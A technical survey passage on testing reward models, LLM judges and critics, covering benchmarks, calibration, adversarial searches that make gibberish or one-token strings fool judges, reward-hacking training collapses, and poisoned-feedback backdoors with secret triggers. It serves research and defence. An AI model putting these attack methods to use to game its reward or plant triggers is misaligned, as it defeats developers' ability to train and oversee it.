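The good and bad responses should not differ in a superficial feature that reveals which is which. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found such a feature in the maths problems of RewardBench, a widely used public test. Every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one had it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered ranking accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%.

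The developer then scores every response and reports the results by category, giving the number of pairs in each and highlighting the worst category. If a judge compares two responses at a time, the developer should present each pair in both orders, because the result may depend on which response comes first.

### What to measure

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

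The *gold-preference rate* is the same calculation for pairs in which the worse response was written to look good despite a flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) counts ties as failures. A rate well below 50% means that the model systematically scores the flawed response higher.

*Score change* is the difference $r(x,y) - r(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ between the scores before and after an edit that preserves meaning. The units are arbitrary, so it helps to divide by the standard deviation of the scores for different responses to the same prompt. If the edit changes the prompt, all the scores may shift by the same harmless constant, so it is better to compare the gaps between responses. Some edits also justify a lower score because they make the answer look worse without changing its meaning, such as wrapping it in twenty quotation marks. For this reason, Wu and colleagues mainly count changes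 in ranking.

*Calibration error* compares confidence with accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model's confidence in its own ranking is $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ pairs into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

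Suppose 100 pairs have a score difference of 2, which implies 88% confidence, but the model ranks only 70 of them correctly. Another 100 pairs have a difference of 0.5, which implies 62% confidence, and the model ranks 62 correctly. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.18 and 0, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.09.

### An average that hides a failure

Suppose the customer-service reward model gets these results:

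| Category | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questions | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Misspelt questions | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Translated answers | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| Answers that omit a needed warning | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 868 | 86.8% |

The reward model's accuracy is 86.8%, or 75% when the four categories are weighted equally, and both figures are well above chance. But when the chatbot writes one answer with the warning and one without it, the reward model wrongly scores the one without it higher 70% of the time. Training the chatbot on these scores would teach it to leave warnings out.

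The number of pairs matters too. With 100 pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the last category runs from about 21% to 39%, so the model is clearly worse than chance. If the category had only ten pairs and the model got three right, random guessing would do at least that badly 17% of the time.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

In an early experiment, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of changing prompts and responses separately. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* describes how they tested a public reward model on pairs of English summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both. Translating the prompts may have reduced accuracy less because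 the two summaries in a pair share a prompt, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Calibration error was 14.5% on the originals, 10.8% with translated prompts and 20.0% with translated responses. LeVine and colleagues also garbled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When the responses were lightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became overconfident. When they were heavily garbled, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text. The better calibration isn't reassuring, since a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless. The overconfidence near the training data is more worrying, because a policy's responses reach that region first as they drift.

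The scores themselves were only weakly useful for detecting unfamiliar input. LeVine and colleagues computed a familiarity measure from the scores of the two responses in each pair. It rated a pair with translated responses as less familiar than an ordinary pair 73% of the time, and a pair with translated prompts 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Edits that should not matter

Wu and colleagues built a much broader test by applying 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench pairs. Some edits use templates, such as one that pastes the better response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore that response. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and text converted to speech and back. The rest target particular subjects, such as code, where one edit adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one.

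The ten leading models tested had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and models of every type and size lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Seven were classifiers, which output a score directly. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so the original benchmark was unreliable even for picking the best model.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating, the loss for each example is

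$$(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$ in the main experiments. The table gives accuracy before and after the edits.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Training on paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

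Training on paraphrases reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, even though most of the edits were not paraphrases. But part of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On the edited pairs, the new model's accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher than the standard model's in three categories and 2 points lower in safety, where the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell further. When each reward model was used to select the best of 64 responses, the new model's selections won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so a human comparison would be stronger evidence.

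### A statistical test for lost confidence

Ranking accuracy doesn't change when a model's confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 55%, because the model still ranks that answer higher. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for such losses. For each pair, it subtracts the model's confidence in the right answer after an edit from its confidence before. It then divides the mean of these differences by their standard deviation to get the *effect size*, which measures how serious the loss is.

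A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a loss at least as large as the one observed. If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random $B$ times and counts the number of flips, $c$, that give a loss at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. For example, if confidence falls by 0.04 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect size is 0.2. The p-value is then about 0.02 with 100 pairs and about 0.16 with 25. Zang and colleagues reject a model only if the loss is statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance.

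Testing many edits makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a model unaffected by any of the edits still has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Zang and colleagues adjust the significance thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures.

An audit of 26 models used ten edits to chat examples. Translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Only four models had no significant loss of confidence under any edit. Changes to responses did more harm than noise in prompts, which agrees with the translation experiment, although here the responses and prompts were edited in different ways. Some of the loss from synonyms may be justified, since a synonym can change the meaning.

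Zang and colleagues tested whether the audit predicts training results, using five models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each model to train one policy on clean data and another on perturbed data, then had GPT-4o compare the two. Policies trained on perturbed data tended to win less often when the model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation would probably be weaker among ordinary candidates, because choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen it.

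### Answers written to fool the model

RewardHackBench, the test set from Liu and colleagues, contains 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each good answer to include one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a preference for longer answers could not explain many failures.

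Eight public reward models preferred the good answer to the flawed one at average rates from 67.5% to 84.1%, and each scored below 70% in at least one category. The difference between categories was clearest in a model with 3 billion parameters that averaged 74.2%. It ranked every pair correctly in one category of broken reasoning, but preferred the good answer in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%) when the flawed answer left out appropriate hedges. Larger models were not reliably better, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than one with 3 billion.

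Liu and colleagues also repaired the models without retraining them. The last step of such a reward model is a dot product, $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is a vector that the network computes from the text. They took training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the change in $h$ from the good answer to the flawed one, which gave one direction for each weak category. They then subtracted from $w$ its component along these directions:

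$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ projects onto the span of the directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Gold-preference rates in the weak categories rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. In the other categories, they rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three. The test pairs for the weak categories came from the same process as the pairs that supplied the directions. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models, and doing so might still expose other weaknesses.

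### What accuracy predicts about use

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether accuracy on a fixed set predicts usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five domains the model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. This is harder than ranking pairs. A model that ranks the good response above any one bad response 90% of the time ranks it above all three between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often its errors coincide.

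The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model scores higher if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. The best model in 2025 averaged 84.1% across the domains, with 98.4% on detecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on judging whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

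For best-of-16, average benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with average performance on seven other tasks across 113 reward models. The benchmark was less predictive for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and policy started from different base models, even if the reward model scored well. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

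*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. The best model reached 75.9% accuracy in its best domain. Accuracy on the benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 performance and 0.37 with PPO performance. The validation study compared only six reward models, and with six a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study can't establish the relationship that Ma and colleagues describe as strong. The benchmark did predict downstream performance better than two earlier benchmarks for personal preferences.

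### Checking a critic against actual returns

A developer can test a critic without pairs, because the return it predicts can be measured. The developer puts the agent in a state, runs the policy from there $K$ times and compares the mean return, which is a *Monte Carlo* estimate of the state's value, with the critic's prediction. In CoinRun, this check would have shown that the critic's value for an end wall with no coin was too high.

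The estimate is noisy. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the true chance of success is $p$, the standard error over $K$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.11 for 20 runs and 0.03 for 256. Computing the estimate can also be slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter language model took 3 to 6 seconds per step in an interactive environment. At that speed, a hundred runs of 20 steps from a single state would take about two to three hours if done one after another. *ProAct* instead uses a random policy for the runs, which is fast but measures the value of the random policy rather than the language model's.

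Text makes it easy to return to a state, because the model can continue from a partial answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used this to check the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, running 256 continuations from each reasoning step. The critic often gave high values to hopeless states and low values to promising ones. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps at close to the chance rate. Its errors were also larger at later reasoning steps, perhaps because those steps were less like its training data.

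Yet the critic had passed the standard check. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score this well even if its predictions ignore the individual steps. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the critic outputs the problem's success rate at every step. The variance of the returns is 0.25 and the unexplained variance is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, so the explained variance is 0.81.

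More recent measurements suggest that critics behave somewhat like this. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a PPO critic with a baseline that gives every step the average reward of all answers to the same problem. On about 5,000 intermediate states from unseen maths problems, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161 and the baseline's was 0.164. After training on the same problems, the critic's error was still 0.152. Some of this error is noise, because each reference value came from only 20 runs. But grouping answers that had reached the same intermediate numbers cut the error to 0.136, so the states contained information that the critic had missed.

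Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call the problem *value flattening*. In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the true chance of success often changed sharply within an answer while the critic's prediction barely moved. They trace this partly to the training target. Every token in an answer gets the same target, the final reward $R$, so the average loss over $T$ predictions $v_t$ with mean $\bar v$ splits into two parts:

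$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the critic that minimises this loss would still predict the true values, because different continuations from the same state would have different rewards. The penalty therefore matters when data are limited. Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three well-separated positions in each answer. This cut the squared error in the critic's values by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

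The accuracy a critic needs depends on how training uses it. In PPO, this is controlled by a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, training compares the actual return with the critic's prediction. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that an imperfect critic then makes the policy's gradient noisier but not biased. At $\lambda = 0$, training relies on the immediate reward and the change in the critic's estimate, so errors in the critic can push the policy in the wrong direction. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) trains language models at this setting and stresses that it requires an accurate critic. For that use, a developer should test whether the critic can rank possible next steps. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares critics this way and finds that better value estimates can lead to better policies.

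### Comparing whole reward functions

In simulators and games, a developer may have the true reward function and want to know how close a learned one is to it. Comparing the two number by number can be misleading, because very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change which policy is best. *Potential shaping* doesn't change it either. This method gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless path from $s_0$, the discounted sum of the added terms is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy.

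*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The expectation is over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$ drawn independently from chosen distributions. Potential shaping adds terms that cancel in this expression. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms, the distance is

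$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The EPIC paper proves that this distance bounds how much return a policy loses when it is optimal for the wrong reward. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments.

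*STARC* (2023) generalises this approach into a family of distances that standardise the two functions, rescale them to a common size and measure the remaining difference. The calculation is simpler when the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, as in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which tests a reward model that scores images of the state. Standardising then just subtracts a constant, so calculating EPIC requires only the ordinary correlation between the two rewards.

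These distances help a developer avoid rejecting a learned reward for harmless differences, but they depend on the chosen distribution of states and actions. A large error in a rare state may barely affect the correlation. A distance of zero also doesn't guarantee equally good training. For example, halving all the rewards doesn't change the EPIC distance, but it doubles the relative weight of a fixed KL penalty. The method also requires a true reward function to compare against, and chatbot developers usually don't have one.

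### Inputs nobody thought of

If a reward model ranks all 300 pairs in a category correctly, its error rate there is probably below 1%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. But this applies only to inputs from the same source as the 300. The model could also still be wrong on one input in a thousand, and best-of-1,000 sampling would often find such an input. Adding random strings to the set would not have exposed the reward model that gave gibberish high scores, because only a search found the strings it overrated.

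A public set also becomes less informative as developers select and tune models on it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other groups' models than for their own. They suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the old version. Keeping a set private and adding new pairs reduce this problem, but people still have to think of the new pairs. Wu and colleagues wrote their edits by hand without targeting any model, and expect edits learned against a particular model to do more damage.

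## Searching for inputs that fool a reward model or judge

Developers can use a fixed test set to estimate how often a value function fails on similar inputs. To look for the inputs on which it fails worst, they can run a search guided by the function's outputs. The result depends on the attacker they assume, so they first have to decide what the attacker can see, how much the attacker can try, and what counts as success.

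### Setting up the search

The attacker may have the model's weights or see only its scores, and a judge that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals even less. There may also be limits on how many scores the attacker can request, how long an input can be and what form it can take, such as a rule that it must be readable. Deciding whether an attack succeeded requires a label that doesn't depend on the function under test. For example, an attack on a reward model succeeds if gibberish outscores a good answer to the same prompt, and an attack on a judge succeeds if the judge accepts a response that contains no answer.

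The developer also needs a random baseline, which tries inputs of the same kind without using the scores to choose them. With enough tries, a search can succeed by luck, as in best-of-$n$. If each random input has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent tries will succeed 63% of the time, so a guided search that fools the function on 63% of prompts after 100 tries each is no better than random search. If a search finds nothing, a different method or a larger budget might still succeed.

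### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish with a method called TOMPA, which needs only the target reward model's scores. A language model first writes an ordinary response as a sequence of token numbers. A fixed mapping then changes what the numbers stand for, which turns the fluent response into gibberish. The mapping either decodes the numbers with a different model family's tokenizer or randomly shuffles the vocabulary. The reward model then scores the gibberish as an answer to the original prompt.

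The attacking model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a mapping turns each response into gibberish, which is then scored. Training makes a response more probable if its gibberish scored above the average of the eight, and less probable if it scored below. Because the mapping never changes, the model can learn which of its words turn into high-scoring gibberish. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning, searches only readable text.

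Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, and each pass through them required 80,000 scores. The main target, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, was an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama. The second was a similar model based on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each, and counted how many responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

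| Responses | Llama-based model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack with another tokenizer | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored low, so unfamiliarity alone does not produce a high score. The shuffled text also scored badly before training, averaging −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only 1.1% of it scored higher than GPT-5. The high scores therefore come from particular patterns that the search found.

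The random baseline had 800 attempts, far fewer than the attacker, but more attempts would probably not have helped. On the Llama-based model, the best of eight random strings scored on average 1.1 points above the mean of the eight. If the scores of random strings follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.8, and GPT-5's average is more than 25 standard deviations above the random strings' average.

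The high scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from the other-tokenizer attack and rescored them. At 1,792 tokens the average score was about +7, well below GPT-5's, but at the full 2,048 tokens it was above +30. A test with only short inputs would have missed this flaw. A length limit would have blocked these responses, but an attacker who trained under that limit might find others.

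### Short strings that fool judges

Judges can fail on much shorter inputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer and output "yes" or "no". Developers use such judges to supply rewards when they train models on questions with known answers. The researchers replaced the response with one of ten strings that contain no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase for opening a solution, so every "yes" was a false positive. The table gives false positive rates across the ten strings and five sets of questions.

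| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and question set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The paper's headline figure, false-positive rates as high as 80%, is close to the worst judge's average, and some combinations had higher rates. Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined low false-positive rates with good agreement with GPT-4o, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6%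 to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot in mathematics, cutting the 72-billion model's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question, the rate was still 50.1%.

As a repair, Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge, Master-RM, on an existing set of 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 truncated ones. To make the truncated answers, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question and kept only the first sentence, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled all of these "no" and excluded the ten test strings. Master-RM, which has 7 billion parameters, agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

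Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the judging task. As the table shows, training the same base model on the 160,000 graded answers alone cut its average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments reduced that rate to 0.1% and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

### An automated search against the repaired judge

People came up with the ten strings and might have missed others. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search using the judge's own token probabilities. For each of 50 questions, the method starts with the 300 tokens to which the judge assigns the highest probability of beginning a solution. It extends them one token at a time, up to seven tokens, and keeps fewer candidates at each step. It then submits each candidate as the whole response and checks whether the judge gives "yes" a higher probability than "no".

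Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge was fooled by at least one discovered string on more than 90% of the questions it would otherwise have judged correctly. Zhao and colleagues' ten strings achieved 54% to 72% on average, but this comparison favours larger pools because each extra string is another chance to fool the judge. One pool had 936 strings. If each had an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge on a given question, at least one would succeed on over 99.9% of questions. The median rate for a single string, 30.3%, is a better measure of the weakness.

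The repair held up fairly well. In this test, the ten original strings fooled Master-RM on at most 0.02% of questions, and the new pools fooled it on 2% to 10%. When Li and colleagues appended the new strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing the solution with them, Master-RM accepted none, while two other judges accepted 27.5% and 58.1% on average. However, the strings came from searches on other judges, so a search aimed at Master-RM might find strings that fool it more often. The same pools fooled another specialised judge, general-verifier, on less than 4% of questions, but strings imitating chat-format markers fooled it on 32% of the questions from MATH, a set of competition problems.

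The two studies got different results for some judges. In Zhao and colleagues' test, one string fooled a judge called Omni-Judge on 54% of the questions in one set. In Li and colleagues' test, the ten strings together fooled it on at most 0.34% of questions. The studies may have used different prompt formats, which could explain the gap. A developer should run the search on a judge with the exact prompt format it will use in deployment.

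Filtering the input helps only if the weakness is to unusual characters. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a special symbol, a chat marker or words associated with answers and verdicts. On Omni-Judge, this cut the false-positive rate for strings from other model families from 30.4% to 1.4%. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also fooled it. A single common word fooled that judge on 50% to 87% of wrong responses, depending on the question set.

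The discovered strings can also serve as training data, but the choice of strings matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge on strings that the search had found on other judges. Training on the ten strings that had fooled those judges on the most questions raised Omni-Judge's false-positive rate on strings from other model families from 30% to 98%. Training on ten strings chosen to cover nine different mechanisms lowered it to 4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

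### Paraphrases chosen by gradient

An attacker with access to a reward model's weights can search for failures in fluent text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly. The attack computes how sensitive the score difference is to each token and picks the five most influential tokens in each response. GPT-4o then rewrites the text around those tokens while trying to preserve the meaning. This repeats up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking flips.

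On pairs about harmlessness, this reversed 41.0% of the correct rankings by the Llama-based reward model that TOMPA attacked. For three other reward models, the figure ranged from 30.7% to 53.2%. The study doesn't report a baseline in which GPT-4o rewrites randomly chosen words. If each random rewrite independently had a 3.5% chance of flipping the ranking, 15 tries would also reverse 41% of the pairs. The result shows that harmless-looking rewording can change the ranking, but not how much the gradient contributed.

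The study then looks for signs of the failure inside the reward model, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, called features, and then reconstructs the state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. A few active features then represent each state. A feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in $h$, which may mix several concepts. The study used a variant of this design with 16,384 features.

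For the Llama-based model, a classifier given the features could tell flipped pairs from ordinary ones 94.6% of the time. The same classifier was 50.9% accurate on the raw internal states, which is close to guessing. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, accuracy with the features fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

Repairing the scores was harder than detecting the problem. One method, *feature steering*, suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most in altered text. The other, *residual correction*, learns an adjustment from all the features and adds it to the score. On the Llama-based model, steering restored the right ranking in 29.5% of the flipped pairs and residual correction in 20.5%. With Claude's paraphrases, both restored 17.8%. Steering also reduced a Qwen-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while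 residual correction left it at 83.0%.

### Flaws planted in the preference data

An attacker who can corrupt the training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one, such as a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears in its input.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, introduced such an attack on RLHF. Their attacker is an annotator who adds a secret trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. They simulated this on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Poisoning 0.5% of them, or 212 pairs, had these effects on the accuracy of two reward models:

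| Reward model | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 13 billion parameters | 5% | 77.0% | 28.7% |

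The trigger had almost no effect on models trained without poisoning, so the drop comes from the backdoor and not from the odd word itself. Reversing every ranking of a model with 73% accuracy would give 27% accuracy, so 5% poisoning almost completely inverted the smaller model's preferences. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr found that triggers as short as one token were effective. A developer could search for a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, adding each one to both responses in 50 pairs requires computing 3.2 million scores. There are about a billion possible two-token triggers, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer.

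Getting the backdoor into the policy required much more poisoned data. After PPO training, the policy produced harmful answers to triggered prompts only when the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the pairs, although 3% was enough with twice as much PPO training or when the attack covered a single topic. These experiments reused the reward model's prompts to train the policy, which helps the attacker because the trigger then appears during policy training. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels.

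More recent work finds a similar gap between the preferences a model learns in training and the responses it generates. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the 10% of pairs that were poisoned, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI. Both models favoured that response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for one model and 7% for the other.

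A judge's verdict takes effect directly, without a second stage of training. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of a judge's training data and tripled the scores it gave to an attacker's model. An attacker does not need to be an annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user could plant false facts in a model trained on user feedback. The user prompts the model until it produces the desired claim, then upvotes that response.

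It is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters during pretraining, even though the larger models saw far more clean text. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the share matters more in PPO, but they tested only one dataset size.

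An attack's success can also depend on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed in supervised fine-tuning and found success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples carried the trigger. Rando and Tramèr saw little difference between poisoning random pairs and poisoning the most harmful ones. Even so, a developer who tests only one random poison set may underestimate the worst case.

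*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested its repairs on a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had released with 10% of its training pairs poisoned. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the model's correct rankings on the harmlessness pairs. Feature steering restored 95.1% of the reversed rankings and kept 95.6% of the ordinary rankings correct, whereas suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1%. This shows that a small group of features carries the backdoor. However, the method found those features by comparing inputs with and without the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that it can find an unknown trigger. A developer who already knows the trigger could delete it from the input instead.

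### Would a normal policy write such text?

A developer could plausibly dismiss TOMPA's gibberish on the grounds that a policy trained to write good answers would never produce it. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text, and the KL penalty, which the attack lacks, discourages it from moving away. Suppose the original policy gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish response a probability of 1 in 100,000. A policy that always wrote that response would have a KL divergence from the original of $2{,}048 \times \ln(100{,}000) \approx 23{,}600$ nats. The gain over GPT-5's average is about 26 points, so a penalty weight $\lambda$ above roughly 0.001 would outweigh it. The actual divergence would be lower, because the gibberish is repetitive and repeated text is easier to predict.

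The argument is much weaker for short strings. Li and colleagues report that their strings have a perplexity between 1 and 100, where 100 means the average token has a probability of about 1 in 100. A one-token response with that probability has a negative log-probability of only 4.6 nats. If a false "yes" earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 0.2 to remove the incentive. However, Li and colleagues measured perplexity with the judges, and a policy may assign the same strings different probabilities.

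Training runs provide more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their runs collapsed. Although nobody had shown the policy any attack strings, its responses shrank to under 30 tokens, many of them just phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge kept rewarding them.

Li and colleagues repeated this under controlled conditions with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs. Five of 10 runs collapsed on competition problems, and 3 of 10 collapsed on grade-school problems. After they fine-tuned the judge on discovered strings, none of the 20 runs collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter policy still earned between 96 and 191 false rewards in each of three runs, below the threshold for collapse.

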